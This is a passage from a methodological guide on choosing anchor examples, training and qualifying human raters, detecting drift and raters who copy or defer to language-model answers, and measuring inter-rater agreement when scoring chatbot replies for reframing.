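In this example, which uses invented ratings, eight experts judge six short replies to the person whose friend keeps cancelling. They decide whether each reply mainly offers another view, comfort, advice or agreement, and then rate it for reframing from 0 to 3. The researchers keep the rule that at least half the experts must choose the same category. The Army's limit of 1.333 is a sixth of the distance from 1 to 9, so the equivalent on a scale from 0 to 3 is 0.5.

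| Snippet | Most common category | Ratings | Mean | Standard deviation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That sounds lonely. Of course you're hurt." | Comfort, 8 of 8 | Eight 0s | 0.00 | 0.00 | Keep as 0 |
| "There may be more to this than you can see." | Another view, 7 of 8 | One 0, seven 1s | 0.88 | 0.35 | Keep as 1 |
| "She may be worn out this month." | Another view, 8 of 8 | Seven 2s, one 3 | 2.13 | 0.35 | Keep as 2 |
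| "She may be having a bad month. Did she suggest another day?" | Another view, 8 of 8 | Four 2s, four 3s | 2.50 | 0.53 | Drop |
| "Ask her whether something is wrong." | Advice, 5 of 8 | Five 0s, three 1s | 0.38 | 0.52 | Drop |
| "Good friends let each other down sometimes." | None reaches half | Five 0s, one 1, two 2s | 0.63 | 0.92 | Drop |

The first snippet shows how the procedure has to change for rating a technique. In the Army study, an incident was useful for a criterion only if it belonged to that criterion, but an example of level 0 is useful because the experts agree that the reply does something else.

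The dropped snippets are also useful because they show gaps in the guideline. The experts all recognised the fourth as reframing but disagreed about whether a question can count as a reason, as did the raters in the invented pilot. In the fifth, it is unclear whether advice to ask the friend implies that there is another explanation. Once the guideline has a rule for each case, the experts can rate the snippets again. If they agree, the snippets would make good examples of the new rules.

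A cut-off of half is lenient, because nearly half of the experts could have seen something else in the text. Non-experts can't correct a misleading example from their own knowledge, so a stricter limit, such as three-quarters, makes sense. The three kept snippets would still pass. With only two or three experts, as in many studies, a standard deviation is not informative, and it is simplest to keep only the snippets on which they all agree.

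### Anchor examples for reframing

The examples below use a different situation. An employee spent three weeks on a report and sent it to their manager, who replied with the single word "Thanks" two minutes before a board meeting. The employee tells the chatbot that the manager must think the report is bad.

| Level | Reply | Why it has this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Ask her what needs fixing and send a new version by Friday." | It takes for granted that the report is bad. A 1 would at least hint that this may be wrong. |
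| 1 | "That must have stung after three weeks of work. Still, one word can mean many things." | It suggests that "Thanks" may not mean what the person thinks, so it is more than a 0. It doesn't say what else the word could mean, so it is not a 2. |
| 2 | "She might not have read it yet." | It gives a specific explanation, which a 1 doesn't. It gives no reason to believe the explanation, so it is not a 3. |
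| 3 | "She had two minutes before a meeting, so she might not have read it yet." | It offers the same explanation as the level 2 example but supports it with a fact from the message. |
| 0, near miss | "I'm so sorry. You put your heart into that report, and you deserved so much more than one word. Anyone would feel crushed. Please be kind to yourself tonight." | It is the longest and warmest of the five, but it leaves the person's belief about the report unchanged. |

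The level 2 and level 3 examples contain the same explanation so that raters can see they differ only in the reason. If the level 3 example had offered a different explanation, raters might have thought it scored higher because the explanation was more likely or more comforting.

The near miss shows the mistake that non-experts are most likely to make, which is to read a line like "You deserved so much more" as a new view. The line doesn't necessarily express one, because someone can deserve more than one word and still have written a bad report.

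Raters should see the explanations in the last column as well as the replies. Without the explanations, a rater has to guess which feature of a reply determined its level. The experts should check the explanations too, because they may agree on a level for different reasons.

### Varying length, warmth and subject

Raters look for whatever the examples of a level have in common. If every example scored 3 is long and every example scored 0 is short, they may learn to rate length. The same can happen with warmth or subject, so length, warmth and subject all need to vary independently of level.

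The five examples above don't meet this standard on their own. The warmest reply scores 0 and the reply that scores 3 is matter-of-fact, so a rater could replace one wrong rule with another and conclude that warm replies score low. A second set of examples should include a warm reply that scores 3 and a cold reply that scores 1.

An easy way to write them is to add or remove a comforting sentence. Adding "That sounds like a horrible afternoon" before the level 3 example makes the reply much warmer, but it is still a 3. Some comforting sentences aren't safe to add, though. "You have every reason to think she hated it" supports the person's belief and could make the reply contradict itself, so the experts need to rate the new versions too.

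Researchers can easily miss patterns in the length of anchor examples. On the surgical scale, remarks at level 5 for clarity are supposed to be concise, but the three examples at that level average about eight words, while the three at level 1 average about four. A rater who relied on the examples could conclude that longer remarks are clearer, which is almost the opposite of the definition. Researchers can catch such patterns by listing each example's word count beside its level.

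Anchor examples should vary in subject, including the kind of view that a reply offers. If the examples of levels 2 and 3 all suggest that the other person was busy, raters may look for that explanation. Some examples should suggest another cause, and others should offer a different meaning for the same event or a fairer view of the person's own part in it.

When a study has several criteria, researchers can use one text as an example for more than one of them. On the surgical scale, the remark "Good." scores 3 for encouragement and 1 for clarity. If raters in the reframing study also score warmth, the researchers could present the near miss as a 3 for warmth and a 0 for reframing. This would make the difference between the criteria clear.

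The surgical scale also contains an example whose level is uncertain. The question "Do you see where the pelvic bone is now?" illustrates a 3 for reflection, which is how far a remark prompts trainees to think about their own work. Elsewhere in the paper, Kocielnik and colleagues give almost the same question as an example of feedback that scored highly for reflection. They had used a language model, GPT-4o, to write the original scale. Experts who sorted the examples back into levels might have noticed the conflict.

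### How many examples each level needs

Two theses from Middle Tennessee State University compared rating scales with three and five anchor examples. In *Does Defining More Anchors on Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales Increase Rater Accuracy*, online workers watched videos of a job interview and rated the answers. Those with five examples overrated and underrated the answers less, but the other measures of accuracy did not differ significantly. In *Will the Number of Behavioral Anchors Increase Rater Accuracy in Performance Evaluations?*, students and online workers rated six professors, and accuracy did not differ significantly. Adding examples therefore seems to help only slightly, if at all, at least when raters judge people in familiar roles. Raters new to reframing rely more on the examples than people rating a lecturer do, because most people already have some idea of what a good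 lecturer does.

A single example per level is risky because raters may treat it as a requirement. *Evidence for the Effectiveness of an Alternative Multisource Performance Rating Methodology* (Hoffman, Gorman and colleagues, 2012) describes this as a known problem with behaviourally anchored scales, on which raters mistake one possible behaviour for the one they have to find. In the reframing study, a rater might refuse to give a 3 to any reply that doesn't mention a fact as concrete as the time of a meeting. Two examples that have little in common except their level make this mistake less likely.

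No study described here establishes how many anchor examples work best. Kocielnik and colleagues gave three examples for every level except 2 and 4, which had none. For reframing, a reasonable starting point is two examples per level, one warm and one plain, and two near misses. The ten examples would take about as much space as the guideline, so the rating page could show one per level and link to the rest.

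The sorting procedure favours clear cases, but raters will also meet unclear ones. NCES's *Qualifying Sets* describes the sets of 10 to 12 answers that scorers must rate correctly before they start work. These cover the full range of scores and include common kinds of answer. In some subjects they also include high and low cases within a score, such as a strong 2 and a weak 2. Researchers can likewise add one or two weak cases of a level to the clear anchor examples, provided that the experts agree on them and the explanation includes the rule that decided the level. Raters can get used to other difficult cases when they practise with feedback.

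### Keeping anchors out of the rated texts

Raters already know the level of every anchor example, so including anchors among the rated texts makes the raters look more accurate than they are. Suppose raters choose the same level as the experts for 40 of 80 new replies, or 50%. If the set also includes ten anchors and the raters remember the levels of all ten, the rate rises to 56%, although the raters are no better at recognising reframing.

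When researchers use a reply as an anchor, they should exclude the original message and every reply to it from the study. Otherwise, raters who judge another chatbot's reply to the same message will already have read an explanation of what the person believes and which other views are possible. Zlabinger, Sabou and colleagues (2020), in *DEXA*, similarly divided medical texts by report instead of by sentence, so that no report supplied both an example and a test sentence.

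### Evidence that examples help

Raters usually see the same few examples throughout a task and have to work out which one is relevant. In DEXA (Dynamic Examples for Annotation), Zlabinger and colleagues chose new examples for every sentence. Online workers read sentences from reports of clinical trials and marked the words that described the participants, the treatments (interventions) or the outcomes. Beside each sentence, they saw the three sentences that software had judged closest in meaning, taken from a collection that experts had already marked.

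Individual workers who had these examples agreed with the experts at an average kappa of 0.68, compared with 0.40 for workers who had only the instructions and general examples. The table shows agreement with the experts after the researchers combined several workers' answers.

| Examples and way of combining answers | Participants | Interventions | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar examples, majority of three workers | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
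| General examples, majority of three workers | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| General examples, all workers, weighted by reliability | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

(The paper's abstract gives higher figures for three workers with general examples, but according to its results, those come from weighted answers, not a majority vote.) The last row uses about 11 workers per sentence and gives more weight to those who seem reliable. These workers did better than three workers with similar examples for participants, and almost as well for outcomes. A larger group can therefore partly make up for having less help, but it needs several times as many ratings.

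The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Zlabinger and colleagues reused answers from an earlier study as their data for the general examples. The instructions and the screening of workers were the same, but the page looked different, and 403 people contributed to the earlier study, compared with 26 to the new one. Workers were not randomly assigned to the two conditions, so some of the gap may be due to the workers or the page.

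Comparisons within the new study also suggest that the examples help. Workers found at least one of the three examples useful for 64% to 78% of sentences, depending on the task. When they marked interventions, their average kappa was 0.67 if they had found an example useful and 0.41 if they hadn't. But a sentence that closely resembles others may be easier to mark even without examples.

Marking words is also different from rating. If an example sentence has "16 patients" marked as the participants, a worker can look for the equivalent phrase in the new sentence. But when rating, replies with similar wording can have different levels of reframing. "She was never your friend" and "She may still be your friend" are both about the friendship, but only the second departs from the person's belief. Software that picks examples on the same subject could also show a rater three that are all 0s, which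 might make a 0 seem the natural choice. Researchers could instead show the most similar example from each level, though Zlabinger and colleagues didn't test this.

The method also needs a lot of expert work. The collection contained 1,636 sentences, while a study of 90 chatbot replies might have a few dozen expert ratings. The method makes most sense for a large or repeated study, where thousands of new ratings can justify that work.

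Two raters with surgical knowledge practised using the surgical scale on 30 short written remarks, discussed their disagreements and then rated 30 new ones. Their weighted kappa was between 0.67 and 0.79 on five of the six criteria and 0.44 on timeliness. Agreement on timeliness was probably lower because a written remark rarely shows when the surgeon made it, and examples can't supply that information. Kocielnik and colleagues didn't test the scale without examples, so the result shows only that people who know the subject can use such a scale fairly consistently after practice.

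Phillips, Baxter and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Happy Hour*, report still higher agreement, an ICC of 0.90, for anchored scales in the US military. They work for a consultancy that develops these scales. Their raters also had an hour of training, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the anchors. The anchors are closer to level definitions than to examples. They describe behaviour in general terms so that one scale can fit units preparing for very different missions.

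### How examples can bias ratings

Examples can also make ratings less accurate. Murphy and Constans tested this in *Behavioral Anchors as a Source of Bias in Rating* (1987) by having 180 people rate videotaped lectures. The scales contained examples of good or bad teaching that occurred on the tapes but were not typical of the lecturer. The ratings moved towards the examples. For instance, a lecturer who did one thing well got better ratings if that behaviour was on the scale.

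Half of the raters read the scale before the lecture and half afterwards, and the bias was about the same in both groups. Murphy and Constans concluded that the examples probably affected what raters remembered, not what they noticed while watching. The finding is less worrying for text because a rater can reread a chatbot's reply.

The risk that a single phrase from an anchor will outweigh everything else is greater when the criterion covers the whole reply, such as overall warmth. The lecture raters had to judge a whole performance, so one matching moment was misleading. But the reframing guideline tells raters to use the highest level they find, so one matching sentence can properly decide the score.

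Anchors have also affected the ratings of written texts. In *The critical role of anchor paper selection in writing assessment* (2009), raters scored the same student writing with the same rubric but different anchor papers, one set from a single school grade and the other from three grades. The scores differed in size and rank order. The researchers attributed this to the anchors rather than to one group of raters being stricter overall.

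If one chatbot wrote all the anchor examples in a reframing study, the anchors could change which chatbot ranks first. Raters might treat that chatbot's best reply as the model for a score of 3 and mark down good replies in another style. Taking examples from several chatbots and from human writers reduces this risk, as does defining each score level by what a reply must contain.

Research on job performance raises a more general doubt about whether the format of a rating scale matters much. According to Hoffman and colleagues, researchers have generally considered changes to scales minimally successful, and few have studied them since a 1980 review proposed a moratorium. But Hoffman and colleagues question how the earlier studies measured success. Many checked whether raters became less generous or distinguished more sharply between criteria. Neither is a good measure of accuracy, since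 some employees really are good at everything. Some studies with better measures found benefits.

Hoffman and colleagues added a definition of each criterion and a few examples of effective and ineffective behaviour to a rating scale. They didn't attach numbers to the examples, so that raters wouldn't treat them as requirements. In a laboratory experiment, people who used the scale were more accurate than a control group and about as accurate as people trained to use a common standard. Because the scale included both definitions and examples, the experiment can't show how much the examples contributed.

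Most of these findings come from rating people, in the lecture experiment, the work by Hoffman and colleagues, both theses and the military scales. Those raters had to sum up a performance they had watched or remembered, so they had more opportunity to forget or misremember than someone with a short text on the screen. The DEXA study, the writing assessment and the surgical scale involved texts, but only the writing assessment compared different examples for a rating task.

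Examples are still worth including for raters who are new to a technique, because the case for examples is strongest when people don't know what to look for. The DEXA result is large enough to suggest a real benefit despite its weak comparison. The evidence of bias mostly concerns examples that were unrepresentative or came from a different range of texts, and careful selection can reduce both problems. But anchors changed the order of the scores in the writing assessment, so researchers shouldn't assume that a set of examples is harmless because experts approved each one.

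### Testing a set of examples

Researchers can test their examples by having new raters rate about 40 replies that have reference ratings. They divide the raters at random into three groups. One group gets the guideline alone, and the other two get the guideline with different sets of examples that cover the same levels but differ in subject and wording.

If both groups with examples come closer to the reference ratings than the group without, the examples probably help. If only one does, the benefit depends on the choice of examples. The researchers should also compare how the two groups with examples rank the replies. If the rankings differ more between these groups than between raters who saw the same examples, the examples are influencing the result, and it is worth checking which replies changed rank and which anchor they resemble.

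The test should include a few replies that are worded like an anchor example but belong at a different level. For the employee with the report, one could be "She had two minutes before a meeting and still couldn't find one kind word for you." This repeats the fact from the level 3 example but offers no other explanation, so it is a 0. If many raters give it a 3, they are matching words. The researchers should then add a level 3 example with a different kind of reason and state in its explanation that the reason has to support another view.

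## Training, testing and supervising raters

Raters can read the guideline and the anchor examples in about ten minutes and still misunderstand them. Someone who thinks reframing means kindness, for example, can read both without noticing the mistake. It usually becomes apparent only when someone compares the rater's score for a reply with an expert's.

### Frame-of-reference training

The best-studied way to train raters comes from research on job performance. Bernardin and Buckley proposed frame-of-reference training in 1981 as an alternative to courses that warned raters against bad habits, such as scoring everyone too generously. Those courses had produced inconsistent results. A rater can respond to such a warning by lowering every score, which doesn't help them tell good work from poor work. Frame-of-reference training teaches all raters the same standard for each criterion. In experiments,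 a session may last about 45 minutes, with three to ten people in the room. For reframing, it could run like this:

1. The trainer reads out the definition of reframing and of each level while the raters follow on the rating page.
2. The trainer goes through the anchor examples and points to the words that put each reply at its level.
3. The raters score a new reply on their own, without talking.
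4. The trainer writes everyone's scores on a board next to the expert's score.
5. Raters who chose a different score say which words they relied on, and the trainer explains the expert's score.

The group then repeats the last three steps with more replies. For job ratings, trainers have used a practice video of someone who does well on some criteria and badly on others, so an overall impression doesn't reliably predict the score on each criterion. The equivalent here is a warm reply that doesn't reframe, or a curt one that does.

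The explanation in the last step needs to be specific. Suppose a woman tells the chatbot that her sister left her out of a birthday dinner and must be ashamed of her. The chatbot answers, "You've always been there for her, and you deserved a seat at that table. There may be a side to this you haven't heard." The expert gives this a 1. One rater sees the praise, stops looking, and gives it a 0. Another gives it a 3 because the reply was touching. If the trainer says only that the answer is 1, both raters have to guess why. A more useful explanation is that the first sentence is comfort, which doesn't count, and the second suggests another view without saying what it is.

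Researchers measure the benefit of training with d, the difference in average accuracy between trained and untrained raters divided by the standard deviation of individual raters' accuracy. Woehr and Huffcutt's 1994 meta-analysis found an average d of 0.83, which means the average trained rater is more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters. If training had no effect, the figure would be 50%. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) included more than four times as many studies and found a lower average of 0.50, which puts the average trained rater ahead of about 69% of untrained raters. The later estimate is the better guide because it is based on more evidence.

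Roch and colleagues found that training seemed to help raters most with ranking people correctly on each criterion and recognising which behaviours had occurred. Both would be useful in a reframing study, where raters have to notice the reframe and researchers want to know which chatbot reframes more. But this research is mostly about judging people at work, and the evidence on judging texts is more limited.

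Most earlier studies tested rater training as a package, so it was unclear which parts worked. An experiment in *Rater training* separated the content of the training from the practice and the feedback, and used a more rigorous control group than earlier studies. Repeated practice made raters more accurate, and feedback on the practice ratings increased the gain. The content increased agreement among raters but made them no more accurate than the control group.

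A lecture can give all raters the same wrong idea, which could explain this result. Feedback shows each rater where their score differs from the expert's, so they can correct the misunderstanding behind the difference. Raters still need the definitions before they can practise, so the first two steps have to stay, but most of the session should be spent on practice. Researchers should also judge the training by comparing raters' scores with expert ratings.

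### Three short trainings for spotting GPT-3

An early experiment with text shows that a few minutes of training may achieve little. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked online workers whether stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or from GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Untrained workers were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

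The researchers then gave new groups one of three short trainings before the same task. One group read advice on what to look for, such as repetition and factual errors, and on what could mislead them, such as spelling and style. Another judged three practice texts and saw the answer and an explanation after each. The last group did the same with three pairs of texts, each with one text by a human and one by GPT-3. Confidence in the table is the share of answers that workers marked as "definitely" human or machine. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha for the three types of text.

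| Training | Accuracy | Confidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0.00 to 0.05 |
| Written advice | 52% | 49% | 0.05 to 0.11 |
| Practice texts | 55% | 65% | 0.05 to 0.06 |
| Practice pairs | 53% | 53% | 0.06 to 0.08 |

Only the practice texts raised overall accuracy by a statistically significant amount, and they didn't do so for any single type of text. They had a larger effect on what workers paid attention to. In samples of the workers' explanations, remarks about content rose from 24.6% to 50.0%, while remarks about form, such as grammar and style, fell from 47.1% to 32.5%.

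The practice texts also raised workers' confidence by about 15 percentage points, three times as much as they raised accuracy. If asked, the workers would probably have overstated how much the training had helped. Agreement was also a poor guide to accuracy. Workers who had read the advice and were judging stories had the highest agreement, at 0.11, but were right only half the time.

Training raters to recognize reframing could still work, despite the experiment's results. GPT-3's texts may have contained few clues that raters could learn to use, whereas a reframe is in the text for a trained rater to find. The raters in the experiment also had very little practice, with only three texts.

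### Longer training and calibration rounds

Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020), in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, trained their raters much more thoroughly. They were building EPITOME, the dataset of supportive messages that Kumar and colleagues later used in their comparison with experts. They hired eight raters through Upwork, a freelancing platform, because it let them work with the raters directly.

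Raters first read the instructions and worked through ten interactive examples, which gave written feedback on right and wrong answers. They then had a call of up to an hour with the researchers, and their questions helped clear up ambiguities in the guideline. After the call, each rater scored 20 randomly chosen messages. The researchers checked this work by hand, dropped two raters and gave the others more feedback. Later they spot-checked each remaining rater at least twice, looking at 20 or more messages each time.

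The raters labelled 10,143 messages and highlighted the words behind their ratings. The average kappa between pairs of raters was 0.69, compared with about 0.60 in earlier studies of empathy in face-to-face therapy. Sharma and colleagues had no untrained group for comparison, so their study doesn't show how much the training contributed, and the raters still fell short of experts on some criteria. The study is still a useful model because it combines practice, feedback, a test and later checks. Individual calls are easy to justify for 10,000 messages, but a group session makes more sense when there are only 90 replies to rate.

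Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*, compared raters with experts before and after training. They were studying whether chatbots do the thinking and deciding that people in distress could do for themselves. Seven graduate students in clinical programmes scored users' messages and chatbots' replies on 20 attributes, such as how directive a reply was. The students then attended a calibration workshop about their disagreements and scored a second set. The table shows how often their scores, about 400 in each round, matched those that three experts had agreed on.

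| Rater | Before the workshop | After the workshop | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.2% | 82.8% | +1.6 |
| 2 | 76.6% | 80.2% | +3.6 |
| 3 | 72.7% | 78.7% | +6.0 |
| 4 | 75.6% | 76.4% | +0.8 |
| 5 | 70.8% | 78.6% | +7.8 |
| 6 | 68.3% | 76.1% | +7.8 |
| 7 | 69.9% | 69.0% | −0.9 |

The researchers dropped rater 7. The average gain was 4.6 points for the six who stayed and 3.8 points for all seven.

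Badawi and colleagues conclude that the calibration worked. It may well have, but no group scored both sets without attending the workshop, so the improvement could also have come from an easier second set or from practice on the first. Chance probably accounts for part of the large gains by raters 5 and 6, because an unusually low first score tends to be followed by a more typical one. All seven raters had some clinical training, so non-experts might gain either more or less from a workshop than these raters did.

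Rater 6 had the lowest score before the workshop but went on to reach 76%. If the researchers had dropped the weakest rater before the workshop, they would have lost rater 6 and kept the one person who didn't improve. Raters should therefore take a qualifying test after the training.

In the study, the experts spent 40 hours on the manual and calibration, and preparing the raters took another 15. Together, these tasks took about a quarter of the 218 hours of human work.

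### Designing a qualifying test

Raters have to pass the qualifying test before they start work. The texts in it must be new to the raters, or the test will measure memory. Experts must also have rated the texts independently and agreed on the ratings, because a rater shouldn't fail over a text that experts disagree on.

Random selection can leave out a whole level. In EPITOME, only 293 of the 10,143 messages showed weak communication of understanding, the middle level of that criterion, so more than half of random sets of 20 messages would contain none. For reframing, the researchers could choose five replies at each of the four levels.

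The test also has to catch raters who score warmth instead of reframing. If the two are at the same level in 14 of the 20 replies, a rater who scores only warmth gets 14 right. Choosing replies so that the levels differ in at least eight limits that rater to 12.

The researchers then have to set a pass mark. Suppose it is 14 out of 20. A rater who is right 60% of the time will average 12 but can reach 14 by luck. The table shows the chance of passing for that rater and for one who is right 80% of the time. The calculation assumes that all the replies are equally difficult and that a mistake on one doesn't make a mistake on another more likely.

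| Test | Rater who is right 60% of the time | Rater who is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 replies, pass mark 14 | 25% | 91% |
| 20 replies, pass mark 16 | 5% | 63% |
| 40 replies, pass mark 28 | 13% | 96% |

Raising the pass mark to 16 keeps out nearly all the weaker raters, but it also rejects more than a third of the good ones. Doubling the length of the test improves both figures, but it means paying raters for the extra time and having experts rate 20 more replies.

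How well the test works also depends on who takes it. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants are right 60% of the time and the other 20 are right 80% of the time. If passing requires 14 correct ratings out of 20, about 20 of the weaker raters and 18 of the stronger ones will pass, so more than half of the team will be people the researchers wanted to exclude. Allowing a second attempt makes this worse, because even with new replies it raises a weaker rater's chance of passing from 25% to 44%.

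Before setting a pass mark, the researchers can ask an expert who didn't supply the reference ratings to take the test. If that expert gets 16 out of 20, a pass mark of 17 is unreasonable for non-experts.

The total score also gives every mistake the same weight. A separate pass mark for the presence question, such as 17 out of 20, would identify raters who can't tell whether a reply reframes.

Passing a test doesn't guarantee good work afterwards. The online workers in Lee and colleagues' study had all passed a trial, but their agreement in the main task was mostly low.

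### Self-declared expertise

Recruitment platforms let researchers filter people by self-reported skills, which is much cheaper than testing them. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) shows why such filtering can be a poor substitute for a test. Raters read Reddit comments containing "they" and decided whether the word meant several people, one specific person or nobody in particular. Each rater read an explanation of about 250 words, worked through ten examples and then judged 48 comments.

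| Group | Number of people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers who said they had skills in "English language" | 41 | 68.5% |
| Online workers without that filter | 25 | 69.0% |
| Local students who had done well in linguistics classes | 7 | 80.8% |

The self-declared experts did no better than the other online workers. Hartmann attributes this to the platform's category, which didn't make clear that it meant linguistics. A filter for "psychology" or "mental health" would have a similar problem in a reframing study, because someone could honestly tick it after reading a few books or going through therapy. Some people may also tick a box to get more work.

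The students did better than the online workers, which suggests that academic results are a better filter, but there were only seven students and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.104). Two of the students had also taken a course on gender and sexuality in English, which may have helped them with this pronoun.

Raters' measured accuracy was more informative than their self-declared expertise. Hartmann took the self-declared experts and the students, removed those who did worse than chance on a few comments that required opening the original discussion, and kept the more accurate half of the rest. These 20 people averaged 78.5% accuracy, and 18 of them were online workers. The average somewhat overstates how well they would do on new comments, because Hartmann chose them by their accuracy on the same comments and some had probably been lucky. Still, the platform had capable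 raters, and the expertise filter did not help to find them.

### Check items, feedback and drift

Raters who pass the test can later become careless or gradually change their standard, which researchers call drift. For instance, after a long run of warm replies without any reframing, a rater may start giving a 1 to a reply that only vaguely sounds like a hint.

Agreement between raters may not reveal that their standards have drifted, because raters who all read the replies in the same order may drift together. Researchers therefore need check items, which are texts with known expert ratings mixed in among the others. When a study compares two chatbots, each rater should also see the replies in a different random order, with both chatbots' replies spread over the whole rating period. Otherwise, a chatbot whose replies come late could score higher just because the raters have become more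 generous.

Some check items test only attention. For example, an instruction to choose 2, hidden in the middle of a reply, identifies raters who aren't reading, but not careful readers who confuse warmth with reframing. The check items for a technique should therefore resemble the items in the qualifying test.

A few check items provide little information about one rater. If each batch contains ten, a rater who is right 80% of the time will get five or fewer right in only about 3% of batches, so a score that low is a reasonable warning sign. But a rater whose accuracy falls to 60% will score that low in only about 37% of batches. It helps to add up the results over several batches and to look at the direction of the errors. A rater whose scores used to match the experts' on average and are now half a point higher has become more generous, even if the number of correct answers has hardly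 changed.

Researchers can show raters the expert's score and an explanation after some check items, much as Sharma and colleagues gave feedback after spot checks. This continues the training, but those items can no longer be used as a test because raters know the answers, so other check items should stay hidden. If feedback shows that a rater has been misreading a level for a week, that rater should score the week's replies again. Otherwise, the data will contain scores based on two different standards.

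When many raters miss the same check item, the item or the guideline may be flawed. Hartmann told participants to treat "they" as plural when it refers to "everyone" or "no one". Many instead chose the category for nobody in particular, apparently because another part of the instructions applied that category to statements about all members of a group. Hartmann revised the categories in response to their comments. Researchers should look at raters' reasons for their answers to such an item before dismissing anyone over it.

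### When a new rater joins

A change in the team can alter the ratings more abruptly than drift does. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (Baes, Kang and colleagues, 2026), psychology specialists judged whether news and Reddit texts expressed stigma about mental illness. Between the second and third rounds, a PhD student replaced a professor as the third rater. The table shows the raters' agreement, measured with AC1, which suits rare labels better than kappa does.

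| Raters compared | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|
| Raters 1 and 2, who took part in both rounds | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Rater 1 and the third rater | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| Rater 2 and the third rater | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| All three | 0.62 | 0.22 |

The new rater found stigma in 66.7% of the texts, while the other two found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The third round also had new texts and a new decision rule, either of which could have lowered agreement. But raters 1 and 2 agreed almost as well as before, so the new rater's different threshold probably caused most of the drop.

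These figures don't show who was right. The two continuing raters may have shared an understanding that wasn't in the guideline, and the new rater may have followed the written text more closely. Baes and colleagues settled the disagreements by discussion and revised the guideline. Before the next round, the raters did a training exercise on borderline cases.

A rater who joins a reframing study late should go through the same training and test as everyone else. The newcomer's first batch should consist of replies that the other raters have already scored and that have reference ratings from experts. Before counting any of the newcomer's ratings, the researchers can then use the reference ratings to check whether the newcomer or the team has moved away from the experts if the two differ.

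### Raters who paste in a model's answers

Online raters can also hand the task to a language model. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers through crowdsourcing. Of those 100, 44 reported seeing answers from language models. The true share may be higher, since some researchers may have missed such answers or never looked for them. (Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself, which had not asked them to avoid it.)

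The most common warning signs were a writing style typical of AI and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 28 of the 44. Others noticed that several workers had given very similar answers. Speed is still informative for ratings, but style and similarity are of little use, because a numerical score has no writing style and many honest raters give the same one. Asking raters to highlight the reframe or explain their score provides some text to examine, but a model can produce that too.

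Check items may not catch raters who use a model either, because current models are good at many rating tasks. In Hartmann's study, the best model was right 94.5% of the time and only one of the 73 people did better. A rater who copied every reply into a good model might get the best score in the group on the qualifying test.

Researchers usually hire people because they want a judgement that doesn't depend on a model. Raters who copy a model's answers don't provide that, even if the scores are accurate, and the researchers could have run the model themselves, openly and at lower cost. If the researchers are using the ratings to check a model's scores, copied answers will make the agreement look better than it should, because they are partly comparing models with models.

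In the survey, 31 of the 44 researchers who had seen such answers had taken precautions. About two-thirds of the 31 had warned workers not to use language models, and about a third had disabled copying and pasting. Velutharambath and colleagues point out that it is hard to know whether warnings work, and that a warning may give workers the idea of using a language model. Blocking copy and paste slows cheating, but a rater can still photograph the screen.

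In a small study, the surest way to prevent raters from using a language model to do their ratings is to have them work in a supervised session. In a larger one, the researchers can score the replies with several models and look for raters who repeat one model's mistakes much more often than other raters do. Such a pattern is only grounds for suspicion, because a person can make the same mistake as a model, such as mistaking warmth for reframing. It would be unfair to refuse payment on this evidence alone. The researchers can ask the rater about the pattern, and analyse the data with and without the suspect ratings.

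### Raters who defer to a model's suggestions

Sometimes researchers themselves give raters a model's answers to correct, hoping to speed up the work. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 online annotators, who assigned themes to quotations from community discussions in New York and Boston. Some saw no suggestions, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, either in a line of text or already highlighted on the page. One group was told that the suggestions came from AI.

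The suggestions didn't save time. For the New York quotations, annotators took an average of 54 seconds per item without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them. An extra question about how helpful the suggestions were may explain part of the difference. Annotators who saw suggestions generally felt more confident and said they understood the task better.

The raters also adopted many of the suggestions, which significantly changed the mix of labels. When Schroeder and colleagues evaluated the models against these labels, the models scored higher without having improved, because the raters' labels had moved closer to the models' own.

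The study's check questions did not detect this. Each annotator answered two, hidden among the other items. The overall failure rate was 11.6%, and it did not differ significantly between people who saw suggestions and people who didn't. The researchers had chosen questions on which nearly everyone in an earlier group had agreed. Such questions can catch someone who doesn't understand the task, but they will usually miss an annotator who accepts a model's suggestions, because those suggestions are usually right on easy questions.

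In a reframing study, raters should score each reply before they see the model's suggested score, and the researchers should keep that first score even if the rater later changes it. If raters must see the suggested scores from the start, some check items should have suggested scores that the experts know are wrong, such as a 3 for a long, warm reply that offers no other view of the situation. A rater who accepts most of these wrong scores is probably repeating the model's judgement.

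## Measuring agreement and deciding how many raters to use

After trained raters independently score the same replies, researchers can calculate how well the scores match. The result helps them decide whether the guideline is ready and how many people should rate each reply. Several coefficients measure this agreement, and they can give very different figures for the same scores.

### Two raters and ten replies

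Suppose raters A and B score ten replies for reframing.

| Reply | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Rater B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of replies to which both raters gave the same score. A and B match on seven of the ten, so their agreement is 0.70. This measure is easy to understand, but it includes chance matches. Two people choosing among four levels at random would match on about a quarter of the replies.

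Cohen's kappa, a coefficient for two raters, allows for this:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

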